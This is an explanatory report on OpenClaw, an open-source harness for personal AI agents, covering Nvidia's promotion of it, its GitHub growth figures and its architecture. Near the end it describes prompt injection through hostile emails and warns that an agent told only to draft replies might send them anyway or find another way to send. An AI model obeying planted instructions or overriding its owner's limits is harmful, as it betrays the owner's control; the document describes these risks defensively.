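# Jensen Huang's case for OpenClaw as the operating system for personal AI agents

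## OpenClaw and what Nvidia announced in March 2026

OpenClaw is a free program that turns an AI language model into a personal assistant that can act on its owner's computer. It is open source, so anyone may read, copy and change the code. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger wrote it and released the first version in November 2025. On 16 March 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called OpenClaw "the operating system for personal AI" and the fastest-growing open source project in history. The same day, Nvidia released NemoClaw, a software package meant to make OpenClaw safer to run.

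Nvidia designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first sold for video games that now power most of the AI industry. GTC is its yearly developer conference in San Jose, California. Nvidia (2026) expected 30,000 people from 190 countries at the 2026 event, which ran from 16 to 19 March. Huang opens the conference with a keynote in the city's ice hockey arena, and the company saves its largest announcements for it. Most of the 2026 keynote dealt with chips and data centres. Huang began discussing OpenClaw an hour and 46 minutes into the keynote, according to the time stamps in the transcript (Nvidia, 2026).

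### Language models, agents and harnesses

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on text that produces text, including instructions to other software. It reads and writes in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and companies that sell access to a model usually charge by the token. Inference is running a trained model to produce output, as distinct from training it. The Reuters article *Jensen Huang wants every company to have an OpenClaw plan* (Dastin, 2026) describes inference as "the point at which AI applies what it knows" to answer a prompt.

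A chatbot is an LLM behind a text box, while an agent is an LLM connected to tools so that it can carry out a task in several steps. *Nvidia CEO Says This App Is 'The Next ChatGPT'* (Small, 2026) lists checking in for a flight among OpenClaw's jobs. A chatbot can tell a traveller where to find the airline's check-in page and what to type there, but an agent with access to the traveller's email and web browser can look up the booking reference, fill in the form and send the boarding pass to the traveller's phone. The result of each step goes back to the model, which chooses the next one, so a single request leads to a series of inference runs that each use tokens.

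To do this, the model needs other software, called a harness, to pass its instructions to the browser, bring back the results, keep notes from one day to the next and start jobs at set times. OpenClaw is a harness and has no language model of its own. The user connects it to one, such as Anthropic's Claude, one of OpenAI's GPT models or the Chinese model DeepSeek, and talks to the resulting agent through a messaging app such as Telegram or Signal.

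Kari Briski, an Nvidia vice president responsible for generative AI software, made the same distinction at a press briefing before the keynote. "The LLM is just a piece of the agent," she said, as GamesBeat reported in *Nvidia announces NemoClaw for the OpenClaw community*. Briski also introduced Nvidia's own word, "claw", for an agent that runs for long periods and acts without a new prompt each time. She said people used to ask an AI system what, how or why, and now tell a claw to build, create or make something.

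### Where OpenClaw came from and who owns it

Steinberger published the program on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. It grew out of his earlier assistant, Clawd, whose name played on Claude. The project became CLAWDIS on 3 December and Clawdbot on 2 January 2026, and it caught the public's attention under that last name. Anthropic then made a trademark complaint. Steinberger renamed the project Moltbot on 27 January, keeping the lobster theme (lobsters moult), and OpenClaw three days later because he had never liked the sound of Moltbot.

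The program became famous suddenly, in the same few days as its name changes. Part of that fame came from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched just as Clawdbot became Moltbot. By 2 March the project had about 247,000 stars, or bookmarks, on the code-hosting site GitHub. In mid-February MacStories, in *OpenClaw Creator Peter Steinberger Joins OpenAI*, described OpenClaw as barely a month old. It was nearly three months old by then, but most people had probably first heard of it only about a month earlier. The craze also reached China, where users called running an agent "raising lobsters". TechNode Global reported that the cloud providers Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba had rushed to offer OpenClaw to their customers.

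On 14 February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI. Meta had reportedly made him an offer too (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Just Hired the OpenClaw Guy and Now You Have to Learn Who He Is*, 2026). In a blog post quoted in *OpenClaw and OpenAI* (2026), he explained that he wanted to build an agent "that even my mum can use", and that he thought this would take more work on safety and access to the newest models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote the next day that Steinberger would work on personal agents there. OpenClaw would "live in a foundation as an open source project", with OpenAI's continued support, as Mijares Torres (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*.

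OpenAI hired OpenClaw's author and sponsors the project but does not own it. *OpenClaw's ChatGPT moment sparks concern that AI models are becoming commodities* (2026) makes this point when discussing why large companies hesitate to adopt the program. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog on AI, described the plan on 15 February as a transfer of ownership to a new independent body. That body, the OpenClaw Foundation, released version 2.0 on 30 August 2026. Nvidia does not own OpenClaw either. Like anyone else, it can use the code, alter it and sell products built on it under the MIT licence.

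### What the press expected and what Nvidia released

A week before GTC, Wired magazine reported, citing anonymous sources, that Nvidia was preparing an agent platform called NemoClaw. The Next Web's *NVIDIA is reportedly building an enterprise AI agent platform* (2026) repeated the details on 10 March, when Nvidia had confirmed none of them. Nvidia had reportedly pitched the platform to Salesforce, Cisco, Google, Adobe and CrowdStrike. It would be open source, include security and privacy tools, and run on other makers' chips as well as Nvidia's. Partners could expect free early access in return for contributing to the project.

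Journalists mostly took NemoClaw for a rival to OpenClaw. heise online, in *Nvidia developing AI agent platform "NemoClaw"*, described a platform for companies as "reminiscent of OpenClaw". On 11 March, Ars Technica went further in *Nvidia is reportedly planning its own open source OpenClaw competitor* (2026), saying that NemoClaw "would be a direct competitor". The Next Web saw it as the safe alternative for businesses after a run of incidents with consumer agents. It wrongly blamed OpenClaw for one of those incidents, in which an unsecured database belonging to Moltbook let anyone impersonate any agent.

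The reports were right about the name, the open source licence and the emphasis on security, but wrong about how NemoClaw relates to OpenClaw. Nvidia described NemoClaw to developers as a stack, meaning a set of programs that work together, which "simplifies running OpenClaw always-on assistants more safely". One command installs OpenClaw itself, Nvidia's open Nemotron language models, and OpenShell, a new Nvidia program that restricts what the agent can reach on the computer and the network. Nvidia also promised to help with OpenClaw's own code. In *What OpenClaw Agents Mean for Every Organization*, it lists contributions on isolating models, managing access to local data and checking the code that volunteers submit, and says that the project's governance stays independent.

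Steinberger worked with Nvidia on NemoClaw, appeared on the panel show before the keynote and sat in the audience while Huang praised his program. In the press release, he spoke of "building the claws and guardrails" with Nvidia and others. Nvidia also ran a "build-a-claw" stand for four days in a park beside the conference, where visitors named an agent, gave it a personality and chose which tools it could use. They could run it in the cloud or on their own Nvidia machine, and anyone without one could buy a DGX Spark, the company's small desktop AI computer, on the spot. Nvidia now also offers versions of NemoClaw for harnesses other than OpenClaw, including Hermes Agents and LangChain Deep Agents.

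### Huang's statements in order

Huang praised OpenClaw on several occasions, and the wording changed from one to the next.

- Early March, at a Morgan Stanley conference. Huang called OpenClaw the "most important" software release of our times, according to Zuhair, in *NVIDIA's CEO Says OpenClaw Did in 3 Weeks What Linux Took 30*. GMT8 Press' *Huang Renxun described OpenClaw as the most influential open-source software of today* (2026) dates the remarks to 6 March and adds that he called it the most downloaded open source software in history. The two outlets word the main quotation differently, so the exact phrase is uncertain.
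- 16 March, in the GTC keynote. OpenClaw was "the most popular open source project in the history of humanity", Huang said, and in a few weeks it had exceeded what Linux, the free operating system behind much of the internet, did in 30 years. Nvidia (2026), in its live blog of the conference, also has him saying that OpenClaw "has open sourced the operating system of agentic computers". He then told companies what to do about it: "Every company in the world today needs to have an OpenClaw strategy." (The transcript has "open strategy" at this point, but Dastin's report and Nvidia's blog agree on "OpenClaw strategy".)
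- 16 March, in the press release for NemoClaw. This is the source of the best-known comparison. "Mac and Windows are the operating systems for the personal computer," Huang said in the written statement. "OpenClaw is the operating system for personal AI." He also called OpenClaw "the fastest-growing open source project in history" and spoke of a renaissance in software. On stage he made the comparison with Windows and left out the Mac.
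- 17 March, on CNBC's *Mad Money*. The host, Jim Cramer, recalled the early days of ChatGPT and suggested that OpenClaw "could be the next thing". Huang answered: "This is definitely the next ChatGPT." In the transcript from CNBC (2026) he goes on to describe an agent that designs a kitchen. The user supplies a photograph of the present kitchen and one of a kitchen they would love to have. The agent learns to use 3D design tools by reading the manuals, produces a design, compares it with the second photograph and tries again if it falls short.
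- October. Liang (2026), in *Nvidia backs OpenClaw, putting robotics potential, agent security in focus*, reported on 19 October that Huang had endorsed OpenClaw again, this time as a foundation for robotics above all. He also raised the security problems of autonomous systems, among them "behavioral drift", the tendency of an agent to stray over time from what its owner intended.

Shares in MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese language model developers linked to the OpenClaw boom, each rose by around 20 per cent on 18 March. Dastin connects the rises with Huang's endorsement.

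### The four claims

Stripped of the superlatives, Huang's case comes to four claims.

1. OpenClaw has grown faster than any open source project before it. Huang's versions of this are not equivalent. "Fastest-growing", "most popular" and most downloaded are three different measurements, and a young project could easily lead on one and trail on the others.

2. OpenClaw does for agents what an operating system does for a computer. In the keynote Huang argued for this by listing functions. OpenClaw manages resources, reaches tools, files and language models, schedules jobs, breaks a request into steps, starts further agents to help and exchanges messages with the user in many forms. Those, he said, are the terms in which he would describe an operating system.

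3. Every company needs a strategy for OpenClaw, as companies once needed one for Linux, for HTML (the language of web pages) and for Kubernetes (software that runs programs across many servers). Huang also put this more loosely, as the need for a strategy on agents in general, and a company could accept the looser version without ever installing OpenClaw.

4. OpenClaw has a security gap that Nvidia can close. Huang told the audience that there was "just one catch": an agent on a company's network can read sensitive information, run code and communicate with the outside world. No company could allow that combination, he said. He then presented NemoClaw as the remedy and declared the result "enterprise ready".

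Huang used OpenClaw's growth to support his other claims, remarking in the keynote that the adoption "says something" all by itself. Popularity can show that people want personal agents, but it doesn't establish that other companies will build on OpenClaw, which is what the advice to adopt a strategy for OpenClaw in particular depends on. The security claim matters for a different reason. If NemoClaw did not work, even a company that agreed with Huang on everything else would have no safe way to put OpenClaw on its network.

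## Whether OpenClaw was the fastest-growing open source project in history

When Huang spoke at GTC, OpenClaw had gained GitHub stars faster than any earlier program, so his growth claim is correct by that measure. He also called OpenClaw the most popular open source project ever, ahead of what Linux had achieved in 30 years. It did have more stars than any other software project, but it was not the most widely used. At the Morgan Stanley conference, Huang said OpenClaw had become the most downloaded open source software in history within three weeks. He gave no figures, and the claim is almost certainly false. Nobody collects data on how many people run OpenClaw, so its number of users can't be checked.

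### What each number measures

Anyone with a free GitHub account can star a project with one click, without installing the program. Few people remove their stars, so a project's total tends to keep rising after interest has faded. In *OpenClaw Just Passed React*, Griffiths places a star somewhere between a bookmark, a like and a wave, and admits to having starred projects without ever opening them. A fork is a copy of a project's code that a user makes under their own account, usually to change it. Forking suggests more interest than starring, but many people who fork a program never run it.

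Downloads are a closer measure of use. OpenClaw is available from npm, a public registry of software written mainly in JavaScript. npm counts each time a computer fetches the package, so its figure reflects installs rather than people. Amplifying's *npm downloads* explains that one company's automated testing system can fetch the same package thousands of times. Every update to an existing copy also adds to the count.

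The most useful measure would be active installations, the number of copies running at a given time. OpenClaw runs on users' own machines, so no central service can count them. GitHub stars are a poor substitute. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research that found only a moderate correlation between a project's stars and its actual use.

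### A record for stars

Most of OpenClaw's early growth came in one burst. In late January 2026 it gained 25,000 stars in a single day, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly, and the United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* reports 60,000 in 72 hours. The total passed 100,000 that month. In February OpenClaw passed Linux, with 224,000 stars to 218,000, according to Tianzhou's *OpenClaw Surpasses Linux to Become the 14th Most-Starred GitHub Project* on Star History, which charts GitHub stars. About a week later it passed React, the code library behind Instagram, Netflix and much of the web. Griffiths queried GitHub on 2 March and found 247,191 stars for OpenClaw and 243,438 for React. OpenClaw had 47,700 forks that day, and its stars passed 250,000 soon afterwards.

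OpenClaw averaged about 2,500 new stars a day over the 98 days from its first release on 24 November to 2 March. According to Nvidia's *Nemotron Labs* blog post, it overtook React "in just 60 days", which fits only a later start date. Sixty days before 2 March is 1 January, the day before Steinberger renamed the project Clawdbot. Nvidia seems to have counted from the renaming and left out the first five weeks.

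Griffiths's figures allow a rough comparison with earlier projects:

| Project | What it is | Stars | Time taken | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Agent harness | 247,191 | 98 days | about 2,500 |
| React | Library for building web pages | 243,438 | 13 years | about 50 |
| Linux | Operating system | about 220,000 | 13½ years, since GitHub introduced stars | about 45 |
| AutoGPT | AI agent from 2023 | 150,000 | "first few months" | uncertain |
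| 996.ICU | Protest page from 2019 | 250,000 | about 3 months | about 2,700 |

The gap between OpenClaw and React is enormous, but it partly reflects GitHub's growth. The site has far more users than it had in 2013, so a popular project can now collect stars from many more people. In October 2016, GitHub (2016) put Yarn, a tool for installing JavaScript packages, first in a list of top launches. Yarn had reached 10,000 stars by its second day. OpenClaw gained stars several times faster, but GitHub was much bigger by then.

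AutoGPT is a fairer comparison, because it was also an AI agent and also spread during a craze. It reached 150,000 stars in its first few months and then stalled. OpenClaw reached about 250,000 in a little over three months.

996.ICU, which Chinese programmers set up to protest against working twelve hours a day, six days a week, has no program to install. It gained stars about as fast as OpenClaw did after its first release, and these rounded figures can't show which was faster. OpenClaw was clearly faster if its growth is counted from January instead. Tianzhou's claim of "the fastest star growth in GitHub history" therefore depends on either using the later start or excluding projects that aren't software. Excluding them seems reasonable because Huang was talking about software.

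GitHub has since made the same claim. Its late-August post *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* calls OpenClaw "the fastest-growing project in GitHub history", though it doesn't define the term or name a runner-up. The post also gives the best recent count, about 388,000 stars and 81,000 forks on 26 August. So OpenClaw gained some 141,000 stars in the 177 days after 2 March, or about 800 a day, a third of its earlier pace. The latest figure is "over 390,000" at the start of October, from ClawBeat's *Why Everyone Stopped Talking About OpenClaw?* (2026), an AI-written summary of an essay. Both counts are rounded, but growth had clearly slowed a great deal by then. Over roughly the same six months, a rival harness, Hermes Agent, went from 6,000 stars to 243,000, or about 1,300 a day, according to ClawBeat's *Hermes Went From 6K to 243K Github Stars* (2026).

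A stronger challenge to the record came two weeks after the keynote. On 31 March the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, became public by accident, and the developer Sigrid Jin quickly rewrote its main features and published them as claw-code. The project's page on OSS Insight, a site that analyses GitHub activity, includes its claim to be the fastest in history to pass 100,000 stars, supposedly within a day. Claw Times doubted this because it had found three different star figures in the project's own materials in one week: 50,000 in two hours, 72,000 and 100,000. OSS Insight does list 108,748 forks, more than OpenClaw has, so many people, or at least many accounts, copied the project. If the star figures are even roughly right, OpenClaw, which took about two months from its first release to reach 100,000 stars, lost that speed record within weeks of Huang's announcement.

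### Could the stars be fake?

People buy and sell GitHub stars. Hao He and colleagues describe merchants who sell them in batches of 50 or 100, groups whose members star one another's projects, and companies that give gifts in return for stars. They built a program that searches GitHub's public records for two patterns. One is an account that stars a single project, does almost nothing else and goes quiet. The other is a group of accounts that star the same projects within the same short periods, as they would if a merchant were filling orders. Between July 2019 and December 2024, they found 6.0 million suspected fake stars across 18,617 projects with suspected campaigns. That was a little under 2 per cent of the 326 million stars in GitHub's records.

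Most of the fake stars promoted short-lived projects that contained malicious software. AI projects were among the most common of the rest, which is a reason for some caution about OpenClaw. But He and colleagues also found that many very popular projects receive unsolicited fake stars, probably because fake accounts star well-known projects to look normal. OpenClaw has very likely received some of these.

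The study ends eleven months before OpenClaw's first release, so it can't show how many. Running the same search on OpenClaw today could also flag real users. Griffiths describes users who are not programmers, such as a mother who has OpenClaw manage shopping lists and children's activities through a WhatsApp group. Someone like that who opened a GitHub account, starred OpenClaw and never came back would match the first pattern.

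On 2 March OpenClaw led React by 3,753 stars, or 1.5 per cent of its total, so fake stars at the average rate could have changed the date it overtook React by a few days. They could not account for the 140,000 stars it gained afterwards. OpenClaw would lose the record among programs only if about a third of its early stars were fake, and none of the evidence points to fraud on that scale.

### Why Linux has so few stars

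Linus Torvalds released Linux in 1991, 17 years before GitHub existed and 21 years before it had stars. Huang's "30 years" is therefore the wrong period for this comparison, because Linux collected its stars in less than half that time. Linux developers also hardly use its GitHub page. Torvalds keeps a copy of the code there, but the main copy is elsewhere and contributors email their changes. People who run Linux have even less reason to visit the page. Linux comes inside most Android phones and most cloud servers, and phone owners don't look up their operating system's source code to bookmark it. Even Git, the program GitHub is built on, isn't among the site's 100 most-starred projects.

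OpenClaw doesn't rank first on GitHub by stars either. When it passed Linux, it was 14th overall. Griffiths found that only seven of the top 20 projects were programs a person could install, and most of the others were reading lists and courses. The leader, a collection of tutorials called build-your-own-x, had 470,000 stars in March, well above OpenClaw's count in October. Tianzhou's *OpenClaw Surpasses React to Become the Most-Starred Software Project on GitHub* accurately calls OpenClaw the "most-starred non-aggregator software project".

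Fierce Network reported Huang as saying that OpenClaw was growing faster than Linux, Kubernetes or HTML had. In Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026), the remarks about growth mention only Linux, while Kubernetes and HTML come up later, in the advice about strategy. HTML isn't a program, so it has no star count or download total to compare with OpenClaw's.

### Downloads and active use

In the Morgan Stanley remarks that Zuhair quotes, Huang mixed two measures by going straight from OpenClaw overtaking Linux to its record for downloads. OpenClaw had just passed Linux in stars. It did so in February, roughly three weeks after its surge in late January. Huang was probably thinking of the star chart and called it downloads. Nvidia's own blog post on OpenClaw's rise gives star counts and a figure of 2 million visitors in one week, but no download figures.

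OpenClaw's available download figures are large but not record-breaking. DepScope's *openclaw* page, which tracks the npm package, showed 3,064,463 downloads a week in June. ClawBeat's *Peter Steinberger Almost Deleted OpenClaw. Then 4.7 Million People Downloaded It* (2026) gives 4.7 million for one week, though its headline wrongly treats each download as a person. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* table for 2026 lists 10.9 million a week for OpenAI's programming agent Codex, which is also open source, and 8.2 million for Anthropic's Claude Code, which is not open source. These counts were taken after Huang's remark, and OpenClaw's downloads may have been higher in February. They would have had to be many times higher to beat every open source program ever released, including those that come installed on billions of devices and never appear in download counts.

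Download counts can also swing for no apparent reason. For one week in early May, Codex went from about 1 million installs a day to between 13 and 46 million, then fell straight back. Frequent releases also inflate OpenClaw's count. DepScope listed 219 versions by June, about one for each day since the first release. If every machine downloaded every version, 3 million downloads a week would come from about 440,000 machines. But many owners update less often, and some downloads come from testing systems that nobody uses as an assistant.

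*Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports without a source that OpenClaw had "millions of installations" within a few days of its January surge. It also reports 2 million visitors over the same days, so nearly every visitor would have had to install the program, which is hard to believe of software that ran from a command line.

OpenClaw does well on code contributions, which take more effort than a star. Steinberger said in a talk reported by The AI Corner that in eight months more than 18,000 people had reported a problem or proposed a change, and almost 3,000 had written code the project accepted. The Linux Foundation's *2026 Wrapped* (2026) lists OpenClaw "among the busiest" projects of the year, with 1,171,763 contributions compared with 732,374 for LLVM, a set of programming tools that much of the industry relies on. It calls another project,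 Oh My Pi, "fastest growing", with 132 times as many contributions as in 2025. AI has inflated this measure too. In GitHub's interview, the maintainer Josh Lehman described contributors who each submitted hundreds of changes from automated systems, and his colleague Vincent Koc said some people copied others' proposals to build a reputation.

The ClawBeat summary from October mentions more than 135,000 running OpenClaw installations that anyone could reach over the public internet. That exposure is a serious security problem for their owners, but the count is a useful minimum, since most careful users would not show up in it. Together with the downloads, it suggests that at least hundreds of thousands of people have run OpenClaw, and possibly several million.

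## How OpenClaw runs an agent

The central part of OpenClaw is the Gateway, a process that runs continuously on the owner's machine. It receives messages, calls the model, runs tools and saves a record of what happened. The model can act on the computer only by requesting a tool, and the Gateway can carry out the request or refuse it.

OpenClaw changes quickly. Version 2.0 reworked most of it in August 2026, and Releasebot's *OpenClaw Release Notes* (2026) lists a newer stable version, 2026.11.3, from 10 November. Many guides to its architecture describe the code of early 2026 and are now out of date, particularly on memory and the heartbeat.

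### One message from start to finish

*OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, OpenClaw's announcement post, gives an everyday example. The owner's brother sends an iMessage asking which iPad the owner bought for their dad. Instead of searching for the receipt, the owner tells the agent that the brother has just written and asks it to find the answer and send it to the brother. Based on OpenClaw's documentation page *Agent loop*, the request would run roughly as follows.

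1. The owner's message arrives from a messaging app, say Telegram. The Gateway works out which conversation it belongs to and puts it in that conversation's queue. Each conversation has only one run at a time, so two runs can't overwrite each other's records.
2. The Gateway assembles the prompt, which is all the text the model will receive. It contains OpenClaw's standard instructions, the owner's own instructions and notes, a list of skills, the conversation so far and descriptions of the tools the agent may use.
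3. The Gateway sends the prompt to the model, usually over the internet to a company such as Anthropic.
4. The model returns a request to search the owner's email for an iPad receipt. The Gateway checks the request against its rules and runs the search on the owner's machine.
5. The Gateway adds the search result to the conversation and calls the model again. This time the model requests a different tool, one that sends the brother an iMessage.
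6. The message goes out, and the Gateway calls the model a third time with the confirmation. The model now returns ordinary text telling the owner that the job is done. There is no tool request in it, so the loop ends. The Gateway delivers the text to Telegram and saves the transcript.

The model chose to look in the email, picked the search terms and wrote the message to the brother. Fixed code did everything else, and it runs the same way whichever model the owner has connected.

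Some of that code deals with models that stop too early or not at all. If a model finishes using its tools without writing an answer, the Gateway can call it once more with the tools removed, so it can only write. A model can return the word NO_REPLY to stay silent, but the Gateway controls whether that is allowed. By default, a direct request from the owner needs an answer. The Gateway stops waiting for a cloud model that has sent nothing for two minutes, or a self-hosted one that has sent nothing for five. The whole run can last up to 48 hours unless the owner changes the limit.

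OpenAI's models are a partial exception. According to OpenClaw's blog, they run by default through the harness inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Codex manages the exchange with the model, while OpenClaw still handles the messaging apps, the schedule and many of the checks on tools.

### Channels and sessions

A channel is a connection to one messaging service. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* sets one up for WhatsApp by linking the agent as an extra device, the same way a person links a laptop. Each channel's code converts incoming messages into a common format, so the rest of OpenClaw works the same way for WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack.

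A session is one continuing conversation with its own history. The owner's private chat is a session, and so is a group chat the agent has joined. The owner chooses what the Gateway does if they write again while the agent is still working. The Gateway can pass the new message into the current run, hold it for the next one, combine it with other waiting messages or stop the run.

Since version 2.0, sessions stay open from one day to the next unless the owner sets a rule for resetting them. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so OpenClaw replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. The owner can also rewind a chat to an earlier message and continue from there. Rewinding changes only the conversation, so the iMessage to the brother would stay sent.

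### Memory

A language model keeps nothing between calls, so the Gateway has to put any earlier information the agent uses back into the prompt. OpenClaw stores long-term memory in ordinary text files that the owner can open and edit. MEMORY.md contains facts and observations from earlier work, and USER.md contains lasting instructions from the owner. OpenClaw also builds a search index so the agent can look up older notes that don't fit in the prompt. The index works with keywords and can also use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage. With embeddings, a search for "holiday" can find a note about a trip to Lisbon.

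Starting with OpenClaw 2.0, an agent in a personal installation can by default draw on its other private conversations with its owner, according to the *v2026.8.1* release notes (2026.8.1 is the version's technical number). Something the owner mentioned on WhatsApp last week can therefore affect an answer on Telegram today. This recall doesn't include group chats or other agents' conversations. If the owner has explicitly set private chats to stay separate, that setting still applies.

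OpenClaw adds to MEMORY.md mainly through a background process called "dreaming", which version 2.0 turned on by default. This process reviews recent observations and moves the ones worth keeping into the file. OpenClaw records where each new memory came from. It labels anything derived from a web page, for example, as untrusted and keeps it out of the automatic part of the prompt, although the agent can still find it by searching. Older notes have no such record, so this protection doesn't cover them.

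The command `openclaw memory forget` removes only the notes that OpenClaw can trace to a chosen session or person. The original transcript may remain, along with any exports and backups.

### Skills and plugins

A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a particular job such as filing expenses in a certain format. The prompt lists the available skills with short descriptions, and the model can read a skill's full instructions when it seems relevant. The owner can also invoke up to eight skills in one message by typing a dollar sign before each skill's name.

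In the code of early 2026, when skills had the same name, a copy in the agent's workspace folder took precedence over one in the owner's shared OpenClaw folder, and both took precedence over a copy that came with the program. An owner could therefore change a built-in skill by putting an edited version in the workspace. However, an old copy can silently override a better one. Version 2.0 reports these hidden duplicates, according to the notes on skills in OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*.

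Agents can also write skills. After substantial work, or a correction that seems likely to apply again, OpenClaw can turn the lesson into a skill through a feature called Skill Workshop. New installations do this automatically, but owners can switch to a mode that only proposes changes for their approval. Automatic learning can't rewrite skills the owner wrote.

Plugins, unlike skills, are code that runs as part of OpenClaw. A plugin can add a channel or a tool, or intercept what the agent does. It can also run code before every tool call and block the call. A skill can't block anything, so if it tells the agent never to delete email, the rule holds only as long as the model follows it. The same is true of standing orders, the permanent instructions that owners usually write in a file called AGENTS.md and that OpenClaw adds to every session.

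### Sub-agents

An agent can hand part of a job to a sub-agent, a second run with its own session and model calls. An agent planning a trip might start one sub-agent to compare trains and another to compare hotels, then combine the results. If a scheduled job runs in its own session and starts sub-agents, it waits for them to finish because their output is part of its result.

### Scheduled jobs and the heartbeat

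Much of OpenClaw's appeal is that it acts without a new prompt, which is also what Nvidia means by a "claw". According to *OpenClaw Architecture*, which theagentstack wrote before version 2.0, a timer or an outside event starts an ordinary run, much as a message would. Between runs, the model does no work for the owner.

OpenClaw calls its scheduled jobs automations. A job has a schedule, written instructions and a place to send the result, and it can use a different model from the rest of the agent. OpenClaw's *How automations work* explains that the scheduler is part of the Gateway, so no job starts while the Gateway is off. When the Gateway restarts, it reschedules overdue agent jobs instead of running them all at once. Up to eight jobs normally run together, and more can start if the computer has enough free memory.

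The heartbeat used to be a separate mechanism. At regular intervals, the Gateway woke the agent in its main conversation, and the agent went through a checklist in HEARTBEAT.md. If nothing needed attention, it answered HEARTBEAT_OK and the owner saw nothing. OpenClaw's older documentation recommended the heartbeat for checks that needed the full conversation and could run at approximate times, and scheduled jobs for anything that needed an exact time.

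OpenClaw no longer makes that division. Its *Heartbeat migration* describes how an upgrade turns each old heartbeat into an ordinary job that the owner can edit or delete. A new installation starts with one such job, "Proactive check", which normally runs every 30 minutes and waits until the agent is idle. Its checklist is now in the job's "scratch", a short private note. If the owner has deliberately left the checklist empty, the check skips the model call. Otherwise each check makes a model call, which costs money even when the answer is NO_REPLY.

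OpenClaw also had a more ambitious experimental feature, called inferred commitments, that picked out things to follow up from ordinary conversation and raised them later. Version 2.0 removed it, according to OpenClaw's *Automation*, and the owner now has to set up a reminder explicitly.

### Installation, the browser app and shared sessions

Version 2.0 was an unusually large release. The project had put out 106 releases in 230 days, then went nearly seven weeks without one. About half of all the code changes OpenClaw had ever accepted went into the new version, and 569 of the release's 933 contributors were new to the project.

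The team began with installation. In the manual set-up in freeCodeCamp's guide, the user types commands and edits configuration files. The 2.0 installer looks for what a new user already has, such as a ChatGPT or Claude subscription or a model on the computer, and leaves most other settings for later. The user can then finish the set-up by talking to the agent, usually in the browser app. The team rebuilt that app so that people can return to earlier work or follow a running job live.

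Shared cloud sessions are the other main addition. Before 2.0, a person handing a task to a colleague could not pass on what the agent already knew about it. Now the colleague can join the session while the agent works, or take it over with the history intact. Some jobs can also run on a rented cloud machine or a second computer and return to the main one later, according to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* notes. But Kanerika's *OpenClaw Architecture* (2026) considers the design good for a single team whose members trust one another and bad for strangers or customers who share one installation.

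### What stays on the owner's machine

In a standard installation, almost everything except the model is on the computer that runs the Gateway.

| Part | Where it is |
|---|---|
| Gateway, channels, plugins and scheduler | Owner's machine |
| Tools | Owner's machine, in a sandbox if the owner sets one up; some of them contact outside services |
| Sessions and transcripts | A database for each agent on the owner's machine |
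| Long-term memory | Text files in the agent's workspace, plus a search index |
| Skills and standing orders | Files on the owner's machine |
| Scheduled jobs, their scratch notes and run history | A shared database on the owner's machine |
| Language model | The provider's servers, or the owner's machine if the model is local |

OpenClaw's local files make it only partly private, because every call to a cloud model sends the provider the whole prompt. In the iPad example, the provider would receive the conversation, any memory in the prompt and the text of the receipt. The documentation tells owners not to keep passwords in a job's scratch note because "private storage does not keep it out of the model prompt". An outside embedding service also receives the text it indexes. The contents stay on the machine only if the owner runs the models locally and avoids tools that pass text to other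 companies.

### A mailbox check every morning

Suppose the owner has asked the agent on several mornings to go through new email and draft replies. OpenClaw's standard instructions tell the model to watch for repeated requests, check that no existing job handles them, and offer to create one. OpenClaw has no code that detects the repetition. The agent might propose, "Every weekday at 07:00, I check your new email, draft replies and post a summary here." If the owner agrees, the model uses the automations tool to create the job, and the Gateway stores it. The agent then runs the job once immediately so the owner can see a real result, and deletes the job if this test fails.

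The next morning's run could go like this, with 14 new messages in the mailbox:

| What happens | Fixed code or model? |
|---|---|
| At 07:00 the scheduler starts the job in a fresh session | Code |
| The Gateway assembles the job's instructions, its scratch note, the skills list and the permitted tools, and calls the model | Code |
| The scratch note gives the time of the last email checked, so the agent requests everything newer | Model |
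| The Gateway checks the request and runs the mail tool, which returns 14 messages | Code |
| The agent picks out three messages that need a reply | Model |
| One is an invitation, so the agent requests the owner's calendar for that day | Model |
| The agent writes three replies and asks the mail tool to save them as drafts | Model |
| The mail tool puts the drafts in the mailbox | Code |
| The agent updates the scratch note and writes a summary | Model |
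| The Gateway posts the summary in the owner's Telegram chat and records the run | Code |

The code guarantees that the job starts on time if the Gateway is running, and that the run leaves a record, but not that the agent picks the right three messages. If the model misses an urgent email, the run can still finish normally and appear in the run history as a success.

If the Gateway crashes and restarts after the agent has saved two drafts, it retries the interrupted job once and tells the agent to check what it has already done. OpenClaw doesn't guarantee that each action happens exactly once, so the owner may still find duplicate drafts of the same reply.

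An owner who wants faster replies can use a plugin that starts a run when new email arrives. Because the text of each email goes into the prompt, a hostile sender could put instructions there, so the plugin responds only to approved senders and opens each message in an isolated session.

Whether the agent stops at drafts depends on how the owner set it up. If the mail tool can also send, only the words "draft replies" in the job's instructions stop the agent from sending, and the model might not follow them. The owner can remove the agent's permission to send or install a plugin that blocks the sending tool. Even then, an agent that can run any command on the computer may have another way to send email.

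## The comparison with Mac, Windows and Linux

OpenClaw does some of an operating system's work for agents, chiefly scheduling, but it runs on top of Windows, macOS or Linux and leaves most of the rest to them. Huang's comparison holds up better as a forecast that other companies will build on OpenClaw as they once built on Windows. In the keynote, however, he argued from what the program does. Tidied up from Nvidia's transcript, the argument goes like this:

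1. OpenClaw manages resources, and it can reach tools, file systems and language models.
2. It schedules jobs, breaks a prompt into steps and calls on sub-agents.
3. It handles input and output. A user can talk or even wave to it, and it answers by text message or email.
4. Huang would describe an operating system in the same terms.
5. Therefore OpenClaw is an operating system.

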